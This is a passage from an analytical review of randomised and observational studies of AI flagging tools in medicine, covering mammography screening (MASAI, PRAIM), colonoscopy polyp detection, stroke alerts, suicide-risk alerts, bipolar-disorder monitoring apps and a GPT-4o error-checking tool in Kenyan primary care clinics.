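In the same interim group, radiologists read 30,464 examinations with low scores (1 to 7) and found six cancers, about one per 5,000 readings, or roughly one per 100 hours of work. MASAI did not test letting the software clear these examinations without a radiologist, as Rajpurkar and Topol's case allocation would allow. Doing so would have saved the hospital about 600 hours but might have missed all six cancers.

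### Interval cancers and the 20% margin

An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and a doctor diagnoses before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Such cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening. They were the trial's main outcome because replacing two readers with one for over 90% of women could have increased their number.

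MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, so it tested whether the new arrangement was at most slightly worse than the old one. Before it began, the researchers decided to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in return for the reduced workload. Gommers and colleagues found a ratio of interval cancer rates of 1.55 to 1.76, or 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so the AI arrangement narrowly passed.

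The whole confidence interval would have to lie below 1 to demonstrate a reduction. This one is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The rates correspond to about 82 women with interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other, and chance could easily produce a difference of 11. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

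Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, treats the trial's 12% reduction as real in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, acknowledges that the reduction was not statistically significant but thinks the trial confirms a role for AI in screening. The panel's position is easier to defend, because a service short of radiologists has good reason to want the same results from 44% fewer readings.

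No way of reading mammograms would eliminate interval cancers. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the screening images of 46 women who later had an interval cancer, and in 19 cases they still found no sign of cancer. An AI model had marked the right place in 16 of the 46 cases and the wrong place in 11.

### Earlier detection or overdiagnosis

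Unlike the difference in interval cancers, the difference in sensitivity was statistically significant. The calculation treats interval cancers as the cases that screening missed:

With AI: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

Without AI: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

The formula gives full credit for finding a cancer that would never have harmed the woman. Finding such a cancer is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to unnecessary surgery and radiotherapy.

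Most of the 76 extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. If all of them would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had about 11 fewer. Some of the extra cancers would have been larger by the next screening, and finding them early may have spared those women harsher treatment, while others might never have caused harm.

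The types of cancer found give mixed evidence on overdiagnosis. Hernström and colleagues found 58 more invasive cancers of up to 20 millimetres in the AI group, and 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive kind, compared with 6 in the other group. But the largest increase by grade was in grade I invasive cancers, which tend to grow slowly (100 compared with 67). In situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, rose from 45 to 68, with no increase in the lowest grade. If the software mainly brought diagnoses forward, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group at the next screening round. Sánchez points out that none of the three published analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

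Other screening programmes may gain less from AI than MASAI found, because that trial used one AI system, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists in one region. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pooled three randomised or paired prospective trials, including MASAI, and found 13% more cancers with AI, with an interval from 17% fewer to 55% more. MASAI was the only randomised trial in the review, though a German programme has evaluated AI in more women than MASAI did, without randomising them.

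### Colonoscopy trials with large gains

In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for and removes adenomas, which are benign growths that can turn into cancer. Trials of computer-aided detection usually measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one.

Sánchez describes two trials in which AI software clearly improved adenoma detection during colonoscopy. Repici and colleagues found adenomas in 54.8% of patients when using the software and 40.4% without it. Wang and colleagues found them in 29.1% with it and 20.3% without it. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* reports on a 2024 meta-analysis of 44 trials, in which such software raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. In trials where patients had two colonoscopies in succession, it cut the share of adenomas missed from 35.3% to 16.1%.

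Doctors in most of these trials knew when the software was on and may have searched harder because of it. One Chinese trial listed in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* was double-blind, and the detection rate was still higher with the software (34%) than without it (28%), so extra effort is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

### Colonoscopy trials with little or no gain

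Several newer trials were less favourable. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested the software at four Taiwanese hospitals that already found many adenomas. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* (Lux, Saßmannshausen and colleagues, 2026) tested it in German practices with doctors who had over ten years' experience. A third trial appears in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*, a collection of conference abstracts.

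| Trial | Patients | Detection rate with AI | Detection rate without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repici and colleagues | 685 | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,058 | 29.1% | 20.3% |
| Hsu and colleagues | 1,356 | 58.5% | 53.3% |
| Lux and colleagues | 914 | 34.5% | 32.9% |
| Conference abstract | 1,373 | 54.7% | 53.9% |

The Taiwanese result narrowly missed statistical significance, with a confidence interval from 0.1 points lower to 10.5 points higher. The German trial was too small to be conclusive. Lux and colleagues had planned for a gain of 9 points, and they calculate that confirming the smaller gain they found would take more than 6,000 patients per group. In the third trial, the software did help doctors find sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can become cancer, in more patients (9.0% compared with 6.0%).

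Doctors who already find most adenomas have little room to improve, which may explain the results in Taiwan. That does not explain the German results, because the doctors there started from a lower detection rate than those in Repici's trial. Differences between products may contribute. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pooled 48 trials and found relative gains of 15% to 26% for the three systems with the best evidence. The software also cannot flag a growth hidden behind a fold. *Integration of Endocuff‐Assisted and Computer‐Aided Colonoscopy* pooled four trials and found that attaching a cuff that flattens the folds raised detection by 13% over the software alone.

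It is also unclear how much the extra adenomas matter. In Taiwan, the increase came from growths of 5 millimetres or less, and the number of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, hardly changed. But under US guidelines, 10.4% of patients in the software group were due another colonoscopy in three to five years, compared with 7.2% of the others. Hsu and colleagues cite evidence that each additional percentage point in a doctor's detection rate is associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer appearing after a colonoscopy. That association may not hold when the extra detections are tiny growths, and neither Repici's trial nor Wang's followed patients long enough to count cancers. Given this uncertainty, guidelines disagree, and Lux and colleagues cite one in the *British Medical Journal* that advises against the software and a European one that weakly recommends it.

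### Eleven minutes in stroke care

When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, doctors can sometimes pull it out through a catheter, and the sooner they do, the more brain tissue they save. Sánchez describes a trial at four stroke centres of software that checks scans for these blockages and alerts the whole team through a secure group chat. The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which every hospital starts without the new system and switches to it at a randomly chosen time. Among 243 patients treated this way, the procedure began about 11 minutes sooner with the alerts.

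The trial was designed to measure time, so it cannot show whether patients recovered better. The software and the group chat were also introduced together, and a chat in which a radiographer typed "possible blockage" might have saved some of the same time without the software. The result covers only patients who had the procedure, so it would not include anyone who missed the procedure because the software overlooked their clot.

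### Why the flags may have helped

Sánchez suggests that flags help because they are easier to check than diagnoses. This idea is untested, and it also depends on the task being bounded, like searching a video for a growth. It comes from comparing these trials with the one in which GPT-4 did not improve physicians' diagnoses, but the trials also differed in their doctors, cases, software and measures of success. A direct test would give the same clinicians the same cases, with a flag for some and a finished diagnosis for others.

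Earlier computer-aided detection suggests that a bounded task and a quick check are not enough to ensure good results. It also marked places on mammograms for trained radiologists to inspect. Lång and colleagues cite a study in which detection of in situ cancers rose by 34% after the technology was introduced, with no rise in detection of invasive ones, and other studies in which it increased false alarms and costs. The task, the kind of flag and the readers were much the same as in MASAI. The newer software is more accurate, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

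The trials also did not isolate the benefit of showing where a possible abnormality is. Women in MASAI's AI group could have benefited from the marks, the risk score or a second reader for the riskiest examinations, and the trial did not measure how much each contributed. In colonoscopy, the software adds little more than a box around a possible growth, so those trials do test a flag with a location, but only against no flag.

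There is better, though still indirect, evidence that checking took little time and worked. In Taiwan, doctors using the software spent 0.8 minutes longer withdrawing the colonoscope, and the share of patients who had a harmless growth removed was about the same (4.6% compared with 4.1%). MASAI's radiologists rejected most of the special flags and kept false alarms at about the same level. These results do not show what would have happened if each check had taken half an hour.

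The trials only partly support the idea that success depends on a highly trained reader. In Taiwan, endoscopists who had done fewer than 2,000 procedures improved from 47.9% to 58.0% with the software, while their senior colleagues improved from about 55% to 59%. The difference between those gains could be chance, but *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis, also finds a benefit for beginners. The software may partly substitute for experience, which would be less welcome if doctors who rely on it lose some of their unaided skill. Some bounded tasks may not need a specialist reader. Sánchez reports a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% for the autonomous eye-disease system, although its trial did not randomly compare it with specialists.

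Having a reader already on duty may matter more than the reader's experience. A radiologist in MASAI was going to read the mammogram anyway, and an endoscopist was already watching the video, so a flag added seconds to their work. The suicide-risk alerts at Kaiser Permanente, by contrast, could have required about ten extra clinicians at the looser threshold. No trial has varied staffing while keeping the flags the same, so this explanation is also conjecture.

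## Randomised trials in mental health

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of suicide-risk alerts in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Some of the illnesses these clinics treat, such as Huntington's disease, carry a higher risk of suicide, but not all of the clinics screened every patient for it. The alerts reached clinicians at the start of an appointment, so someone was already there to read them.

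### An interruptive alert and a passive icon

When a patient checked in, a model used diagnoses, medication, past visits and demographic data to estimate the risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days. If the estimate was 2% or more, the health record system randomly chose one of two ways to tell the clinician. One was an interruptive alert, which opened a window on the screen. The other was a passive icon, which added the words "elevated suicide risk score" to the patient's summary panel and opened the same window only if the clinician moved the cursor over it. In both cases the clinician decided whether to assess the patient, either with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard set of questions, or in some other way.

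Under the decision rule described earlier, a 2% threshold treats a missed attempt as 49 times as bad as a needless assessment. That seems reasonable when the assessment is a short conversation. However, Walsh and colleagues chose 2% because every prediction above it fell in the highest-risk tier in an earlier validation, not because they had weighed the harms of the two errors.

Between August 2022 and February 2023, the model flagged 596 of 7,732 visits (8%). The last column of the table covers patients with similar predicted risk in the same clinics a year earlier.

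| Result | Interruptive alert | Passive icon | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 | 832 |
| Clinician decided to assess | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) | no alerts |
| Documented assessments | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) | 64 (8%) |

The rate of decisions to screen was about 11 times as high with the interruptive alert, a very large effect for a change in how the same flag appears. Walsh and colleagues describe the rate as 18-fold higher, but that figure is an odds ratio (17.7, 95% confidence interval 6.4 to 48.8).

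### Deciding to screen and documenting it

Clinicians who decided to assess the patient documented an assessment in 63 of 121 cases after an interruptive alert and in 11 of 12 with the passive icon. A clinician who notices the icon, opens it and clicks "assess" has probably already decided to ask the screening questions. An interruptive alert also reaches clinicians who click "assess" to get back to the patient's tremor and then forget or run out of time. Others may have asked the questions without recording the answers. Clinicians left only 40 comments in 596 visits, too few to explain the difference. In most of them, they noted whether they had screened the patient or that the result was negative. In four they called the alert inappropriate, and in two they said they had postponed the screening.

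The interruptive alert produced assessments in 42% of visits if all 121 decisions led to a conversation, and in 22% if only the documented ones did. Both figures are well above the 4% for the icon.

The comparison with the previous year is less reliable. In 295 visits with the passive icon, the clinician did not use the alert to record a decision to assess, and the published totals imply that none of these visits had a documented assessment. At the previous year's rate, about 23 would have had one. The icon may have discouraged clinicians from assessing patients, but it seems more likely that the trial's count left out assessments they made without using the alert. If so, the rise from 8% to 22% understates the interruptive alert's effect.

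### Why the trial cannot show fewer attempts

In the 30 days after their visits, no patient in either group had a recorded suicide attempt, episode of suicidal thoughts, psychiatric admission or related emergency visit. The researchers had planned for at least 75 patients per group, enough to detect a change in clinicians' decisions but far too few to detect a change in rare events such as suicide attempts. If 1% of patients attempted suicide within 30 days, showing that an alert halved the number would take roughly 4,700 patients per group. Both groups also received flags, so even a much larger version of this trial could not show how flags compare with no flags.

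The lack of attempts raises a question about the model. It predicted an average risk of about 3.4% in one group and 3.3% in the other, which implies around 19 attempts among the 561 patients. The alerts are unlikely to have prevented them all, since clinicians who saw only the icon assessed hardly anyone. Either the model greatly overestimated the risk in neurology patients, or Vanderbilt's records missed attempts that other hospitals treated. If the model overestimated the risk, clinicians carried out many more than 49 needless assessments for each patient who would have attempted suicide.

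### A trial large enough to count attempts

*Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial to evaluate implementation* (Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger trial. More than 50 behavioural health clinics, run by Kaiser Permanente Northwest, Henry Ford Health and HealthPartners, start using the Mental Health Research Network's suicide-risk model in randomly ordered waves, the same stepped-wedge design as in the stroke trial. The researchers expected about 395,000 patients over two and a half years, with the model flagging 4 to 5% of them. The main outcome is the number of suicide attempts, fatal or not, within 90 and 180 days of a visit.

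Patients at these clinics usually fill in a depression questionnaire whose ninth question asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm. The flag matters most when a patient skips this question or answers no, because the clinician may otherwise stop there. When a flag appears, the clinician is expected to go on to the Columbia scale as if the patient had answered yes. Stumbo and colleagues hope to reach people who refuse the questionnaire, conceal their intentions or do not think they are at risk.

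The researchers don't expect flagging patients to prevent suicide attempts by itself. So they plan to check whether flagged patients get more help, such as a safety plan or contact within a week or two, and whether that help accounts for any fall in attempts.

Other changes during a stepped-wedge trial, such as a new crisis line, can affect its results. The analysis adjusts for time, but Stumbo and colleagues concede that the design is less rigorous than one that leaves some clinics without flags throughout. They chose it because health-system leaders did not want to delay the model. All three health systems already had suicide-prevention programmes, which limits how much the flags can add. Closer follow-up could also bring more suicide attempts into the records, making the flags look less effective than they are.

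The protocol's power calculation is puzzling. It gives the trial more than 80% power to detect a difference of 1.5 percentage points in attempt rates, but the expected rate of suicide attempts within 90 days is only 0.6%, which cannot fall by 1.5 points. The figure would make sense for flagged patients alone, since about 6% of flags in the earlier Kaiser data preceded an attempt. Enrolment was due to end in July 2025, with up to six months of follow-up after that.

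### Self-monitoring in bipolar disorder

Suicide-risk models use records that staff already keep, whereas in most trials of bipolar disorder monitoring, patients enter much of the data themselves. Kutcher and colleagues wrote in 2026 that studies of remote monitoring had not yet shown significant improvement in patients' outcomes. A Danish research group has run several of the trials relevant to this claim.

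*Daily electronic self-monitoring in bipolar disorder using smartphones* (2015) describes the first trial, MONARCA I. For six months, patients in the intervention group used a phone app to rate their mood, sleep, activity, irritability and personal warning signs every day, and clinicians received the data. The comparison group got a phone without the app. Monitoring had no overall effect on symptoms among the 78 patients. In a subgroup analysis, however, the monitored patients had fewer manic symptoms and more depressive ones.

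MONARCA II added automatically collected data, such as step counts and phone use, for some patients. Its protocol, *Daily electronic monitoring of subjective and objective measures of illness activity*, assigns a study nurse to review the data two or three times a week and sets thresholds for when she should react. The patient's usual clinician could also see the data. This arrangement resembles the one in the sleep example, with a nurse as the first advisor.

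*The effect of smartphone-based monitoring on illness activity in bipolar disorder* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Frost and colleagues, 2019) compared the monitoring system with standard treatment in 129 patients over nine months. Depressive symptoms were 0.61 points higher with monitoring (95% confidence interval −0.77 to 2.00) and manic symptoms 0.25 points lower (−1.1 to 0.59), but neither difference was statistically significant. Monitored patients reported a better quality of life and less stress. In further analyses, they had a lower risk of manic episodes but a higher risk of depressive ones.

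A clinic should take this subgroup finding seriously because it has appeared in two trials, although such findings often fail to replicate. A protocol for a later Danish trial, *Reducing the rate and duration of Re-ADMISsions among patients with unipolar disorder*, calls for attention to depressive rumination, the habit of going over the same dark thoughts repeatedly. A patient who has to record a low mood every evening might dwell on it more. Alternatively, the nurse may have found depressions that would have gone unnoticed in the other group.

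*Mood Monitoring, Mood Tracking, and Ambulatory Assessment Interventions in Depression*, a 2026 meta-analysis, reports that patients in MONARCA II completed the app's ratings on 72.6% of days and that only 7% of each group dropped out. Low use is therefore unlikely to explain the lack of benefit.

### Does the clinician's review help?

In both MONARCA trials, the intervention group got an app and a clinician who reviewed the data, so neither trial could separate their effects. The same research group tried to separate them in its next trial, SmartBipolar. Faurholt-Jepsen, Risom and colleagues published the results in March 2026 in *The effect of smartphone-based monitoring and treatment including clinical feedback*. They divided 201 patients, most of whom had been ill for many years, into three groups. The first had daily monitoring, elements of cognitive behavioural therapy on the phone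 and feedback from clinicians. The second had the same content without the feedback, and patients in the third only recorded their mood.

After six months the researchers found no difference in mood instability, the main outcome (difference 0, confidence interval −0.16 to 0.16), or in quality of life, stress, or symptoms of depression and mania. This discouraging result is the most direct evidence so far on whether having an advisor read a bipolar patient's data improves the patient's outcomes.

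The trial was limited to patients already in specialised outpatient care, where a psychiatrist may learn of a bad week anyway. Its main outcome was day-to-day mood variation, and a service meant to catch one manic episode a year could be useful without changing that variation. Faurholt-Jepsen and colleagues conclude that smartphone monitoring had neither positive nor negative effects, but patients in every group monitored their mood, so the trial cannot show whether monitoring is better or worse than none.

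A German trial, *Effectiveness of smartphone-based ambulatory assessment (SBAA-BD) including a predicting system*, isolates the effect of the flag more clearly. Both groups enter the same data for 18 months, but only the intervention group's psychiatrists are told when the data depart from the usual pattern. The researchers chose this design because knowing that someone is watching for warning signs may itself affect a mood disorder. The trial's outcomes, time to a new episode and time to a hospital stay, are also closer to what a patient would want from a warning system.

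### An app that reduced recurrences

A South Korean trial in which no advisor read the data had a much better result. The Mental Elf's *Can a circadian rhythm app stop depression and bipolar relapse?* describes the study. Yeom and colleagues (2026) enrolled 93 adults with bipolar disorder or major depression who had been stable for at least two months but had had an episode in the past two years. A Fitbit recorded sleep, activity and heart rate, and the phone measured light. An app gave each person a daily rhythm score, a three-day mood forecast, an alert when the rhythm became unstable and advice on when to seek bright light. The comparison group had a sham app that looked the same but always recommended light three hours after waking.

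Over a year, the 38 people analysed in the app group had 15 recurrences and the 42 in the sham group had 53. Because more people had dropped out of the app group, the researchers repeated the analysis on the pessimistic assumption that the app had no effect on those who dropped out and that the sham group's dropouts had stayed well. The sham group's recurrence rate was still 1.75 times the app group's rate (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 2.88).

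| Trial | Patients | Length | Who responded to the data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONARCA I | 78 | 6 months | Clinicians | No overall effect on symptoms |
| MONARCA II | 129 | 9 months | A nurse and the patient's clinician | No overall effect on symptoms |
| SmartBipolar | 201 | 6 months | Clinicians, in one of three groups | No difference in mood instability |
| Korean app | 93 (80 analysed) | 12 months | The app and the patient | 15 recurrences, against 53 with the sham |

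The Korean app flagged readings, interpreted them and recommended an action, and nobody checked the recommendation. Omitting that check is easier to defend for bright light than for a sedative, because a false alarm about light leads to little more than an unnecessary walk. The trial therefore doesn't support leaving decisions about medication to software. It also suggests that a flag helps more when it comes with something the patient can do the same morning, as Depp and colleagues argued ten years earlier.

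There are reasons to wait for a second trial. The Mental Elf points out that the senior author co-founded the company behind the app, and that the sham's light advice could have shifted some people's body clocks in the wrong direction. Psychiatric News' *Stabilizing circadian rhythms reduces recurrence of mood episodes* adds that the researchers could not reliably track changes in medication. Of the 68 recurrences, 48 were depressive and only four were manic, so the trial provides almost no evidence about preventing mania.

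Kutcher and colleagues' statement is too broad to describe all remote monitoring. It fits the main outcomes of the Danish trials, in which clinicians reviewed what patients reported. The Korean result is only partial evidence against it, because the sample included people with major depression and the app tried to change behaviour as well as monitor it.

In schizophrenia, the EMPOWER trial tested a system that alerted support workers to changes in people's early warning signs, but it was a feasibility study, designed to establish whether a full trial was practical rather than whether the system worked.

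### When illness affects the interpreter

In mental health, the person being monitored often supplies the reading, helps explain it, and decides whether to answer when the clinic calls. Her illness can affect all three. By contrast, a woman's opinion of her mammogram does not change what the radiologist sees. Mania often reduces insight, the psychiatric term for a patient's awareness of being ill. Kutcher and colleagues name poor insight as one reason self-monitoring has had limited success. Depp and colleagues report that patients' own ratings on mobile devices agree with clinicians' ratings more consistently for depression than for mania.

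A wrist sensor avoids part of the problem, since it records a short night whether or not the woman thinks anything is wrong. But the psychiatrist still has to ask her about it, and how much her answer reveals depends on her state. Suppose the psychiatrist puts the chance of early mania at 20% after the flag, and the woman says she feels fine. If 90% of well people would say so but only 30% of people in early mania would, her answer lowers the chance to about 8%. If mania has taken away her insight, so that 90% of people in her condition would also say they feel fine, the chance stays at 20%. The psychiatrist cannot tell from her answer which figures apply.

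A related difficulty with suicide risk is that a person may understand her state well and hide it. Depp and colleagues note that some patients may disclose suicidal thoughts more readily to a device than to a clinician in person. A service that collects such disclosures needs someone who can respond to them quickly.

### Agreeing on a plan while well

The woman and her psychiatrist can do some of the interpretation in advance by writing a relapse plan while she is well. The plan lists her warning signs and whom to contact, and sets out what the psychiatrist may do if the signs appear. She might write that before her last two episodes she slept under five hours for several nights, started messaging old colleagues at 3 a.m. and told everyone she had never felt better. The plan might let the psychiatrist phone her the same day, call her husband if she does not answer, and offer the sedative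 that worked last time.

When the sensor then flags three nights of 4.5 hours of sleep, the psychiatrist does not need the patient to agree that something is wrong before making the call. "I feel wonderful" is no longer clear reassurance, because it is on her own list of warning signs. The psychiatrist can still believe her if she explains that the baby has colic.

Personal lists make sense because warning signs differ widely between people. Depp and colleagues cite some evidence that the signs stay fairly consistent within one person, a pattern that clinicians call a relapse signature. Watching for such signs and planning a response is already a core part of many psychological treatments for bipolar disorder. In earlier work by Depp's group, patients also wrote messages to themselves, which their phones displayed when they later reported a depressed or manic mood. That depends on the patient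 recognising the mood, but a sensor could trigger the message instead. A woman who distrusts her psychiatrist that week might still listen to a message she wrote herself.

The trial evidence for combining a plan with an app is modest. In a trial of the LiveWell programme, 205 people with bipolar I disorder received usual care, either alone or with an app, a website and a coach. 2 Minute Medicine's *Smartphone-based self-management intervention may decrease relapses for patients with bipolar disorder* explains that over 16 weeks the app gave adaptive feedback and helped each user develop a personal wellness plan. That headline is too hopeful, because TechTarget reports that the programme did not significantly improve the time to relapse overall, though it did reduce depressive symptoms. People who started at low risk went longer before a relapse, and MDedge's *Self-management app may boost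 quality of life* reports that their manic symptoms were less severe.

LiveWell showed the most benefit for people who were well enough to make and follow a plan, which fits the idea of writing it early, but the least for the people who needed it most. The programme combined the plan with coaching and daily feedback, so its results cannot show how much the plan contributed. It also did not test permission for an advisor to act without waiting for the patient to ask, which is the part of a plan that matters most when the patient loses insight.

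### Autonomy, surveillance and anxiety

A relapse plan gives the woman's earlier judgement some authority over her later one. She may welcome that, since the earlier judgement is also hers. But people change their minds for good reasons, and a psychiatrist following the plan could mistake a new love affair or a justified quarrel for a symptom. The plan is safer if it only authorises a conversation, so that they decide on treatment there, and if she can revise it whenever she is well.

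Patients and clinicians similarly feared that suicide-risk models could lead to coercive or inappropriate treatment. Stumbo and colleagues reply that their model prompts an assessment and leaves everything afterwards to the clinician. That is true of the software, but the assessment can end in a referral to an emergency department or a hospital, so the flag makes those outcomes more likely. Patients in that trial and at Vanderbilt did not give individual consent. Walsh and colleagues' reason was that asking a patient to join a study of suicide screening would probably have prompted the conversation whose frequency they wanted to measure.

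Continuous monitoring also raises the question of who else sees the data. Depp and colleagues cite a 2015 review that found 75% of commercial apps for managing bipolar disorder had no privacy policy. They favour letting patients choose which data to share and who receives the warnings. But a patient who feels wonderful during mania may switch off the sensor when it would be most useful. The relapse plan can specify whether a sensor that stops sending data should prompt a phone call. If the patient decides while well that it should not, the clinic has to accept that it will miss some episodes.

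It is still unclear whether monitoring and its warnings make people anxious. In MONARCA II, monitored patients reported less stress than the others, perhaps because a nurse was looking at their data. But they also had a higher risk of depressive episodes, which is a stronger reason for caution than the possibility of anxiety. A clinic that offers daily mood ratings should watch for worsening depression and let patients who find the ratings upsetting stop them and keep only the sensor.

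## Observation of services in routine use

A trial usually lasts a few months or years and follows clinicians who agreed to take part. A service that has adopted an AI system can supply records from all its staff, including those who are not enthusiastic about it, for as long as the system is in use. These records can cover enough people to count rare outcomes and show whether staff respond to flags differently in the second year than in the first week.

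Observational studies are less useful for working out what caused a difference, because most services don't choose at random who uses the AI. If the best radiologists are also the keenest to use new software, their patients may do better even if the software has no effect. Statisticians call this confounding, and they can adjust only for the confounders they have thought of and measured.

### Mammography screening in Germany

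In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a conference discusses it if either finds it suspicious. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 463,094 women screened at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The study, known as PRAIM, included 119 radiologists and mammography machines from five manufacturers, whereas MASAI used only one make of machine. For each examination, the radiologists chose whether to use AI software from the company Vara. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers had used the software.

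The software gives an assessment only when its confidence is high. It tagged the least suspicious 57% of examinations as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it provides a "safety net": the radiologist first reads the mammogram without help, and if she judges it unsuspicious, a warning appears with the suspicious area marked. She then either changes her assessment or rejects the warning. The warning therefore cannot influence her first reading, although the "normal" tag on other cases is visible from the start.

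The safety net applied to 3,959 of the 260,739 AI-supported examinations. Radiologists saw the warning in 2,233 of these and accepted it in 1,077. They recalled 541 of the women and found cancer in 204, or about one cancer for every 11 warnings. Eisemann and colleagues say the radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, though the second reader might have caught some.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). More than half of the increase came from in situ cancers, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Some of these in situ cancers might never have caused harm. MASAI's researchers have since counted interval cancers, but PRAIM's had not yet done so.

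### When radiologists choose which cases get AI

The adjustment was necessary because the radiologists did not use the software evenly. Some read all the cases tagged "normal" in the AI viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest. They switched because the old software could enlarge all four images of a patient at once, which helps with difficult cases, and because the conference ran more smoothly if everyone had marked the images in the same program. As a result, 59.4% of the AI-supported examinations had a "normal" tag, compared with 53.3% of the others, so the AI group contained easier cases and fewer cancers.

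Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan. They gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without the software, given the pair of readers and the AI's tag. A pair who used the software for every case counted for very little because they had no unaided readings for comparison.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
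|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment widened the difference in cancers found and reversed the difference in recalls. The claim that AI found more cancers without recalling more women therefore depends on the statistical model. The model is reasonable, and the higher unadjusted recall rate probably came from radiologists who recall many women with or without AI. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI, they found a difference of 0.8%, close to the zero expected. But the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, which does not rule out a bias about two-thirds as large as the reported benefit. Vara also employs some of the researchers.

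Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the "normal" tag may reduce needless recalls by exploiting automation bias. The same bias could also lead radiologists to miss cancers. Among examinations tagged "normal", radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 in the AI group and 2.3 per 10,000 in the other group. At the other group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found 36 cancers instead of 20. Chance or differences between the readers could explain this gap, and radiologists in the AI group recalled a slightly larger share of these women, which does not suggest carelessness. Even if they did miss 16 cancers, that number would be small compared with the 204 found after a warning.

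### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to look for errors in visit records. An earlier version, described in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, worked only when the clinician pressed a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits.

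The new version of AI Consult runs whenever the clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medication. It returns green for no concerns, yellow for moderate ones and red for a safety problem. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can ignore. Red interrupts her with an alert that she must acknowledge, but she can then leave the record unchanged. Unlike a sleep monitor, AI Consult flags the clinician's own decisions, with reasons and a suggested action.

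Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, so this study has less confounding than PRAIM. The Penda study covered nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the records of 5,666 visits. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

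| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits with an error, without it | Visits with an error, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 28% | 19% |
| Investigations | 10% | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 57% | 49% |

These are useful reductions, but about half of the visits with AI Consult still contained a treatment error. The physicians also still found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of cases where the tool's last response on the diagnosis was green, compared with 46.2% where it was red.

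Physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. They judged visits from the written record, so a clinician who asked the same questions but wrote down more of the answers would have appeared to improve. OpenAI funded the study, helped write it and selected the physicians.

Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients did not answer. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

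### Coaching clinicians to respond to red alerts

Penda tracked the share of visits that clinicians "left in red", meaning that the tool's last response on at least one part of the visit was red. It could also calculate this for clinicians without the tool, because the software ran silently during their visits. In the first weeks, both groups left 35 to 40% of visits in red, so showing clinicians the alerts hardly changed what they did.

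Managers then explained the tool's strengths and limits, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to coach the others, and told each clinician how her rate compared with her colleagues'. Many clinicians were surprised by their own rates. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month and 13% afterwards. Coaching probably helped, but Penda had also adjusted the alerts and made the software faster, so the study cannot separate these effects.

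Clinicians with the tool also began to get fewer initial red alerts. The share of their visits with an initial red alert on at least one part of the record fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45 to 50% in the other group. They may have become better clinicians or learned to write records that the software would not mark red.

### The trial that followed

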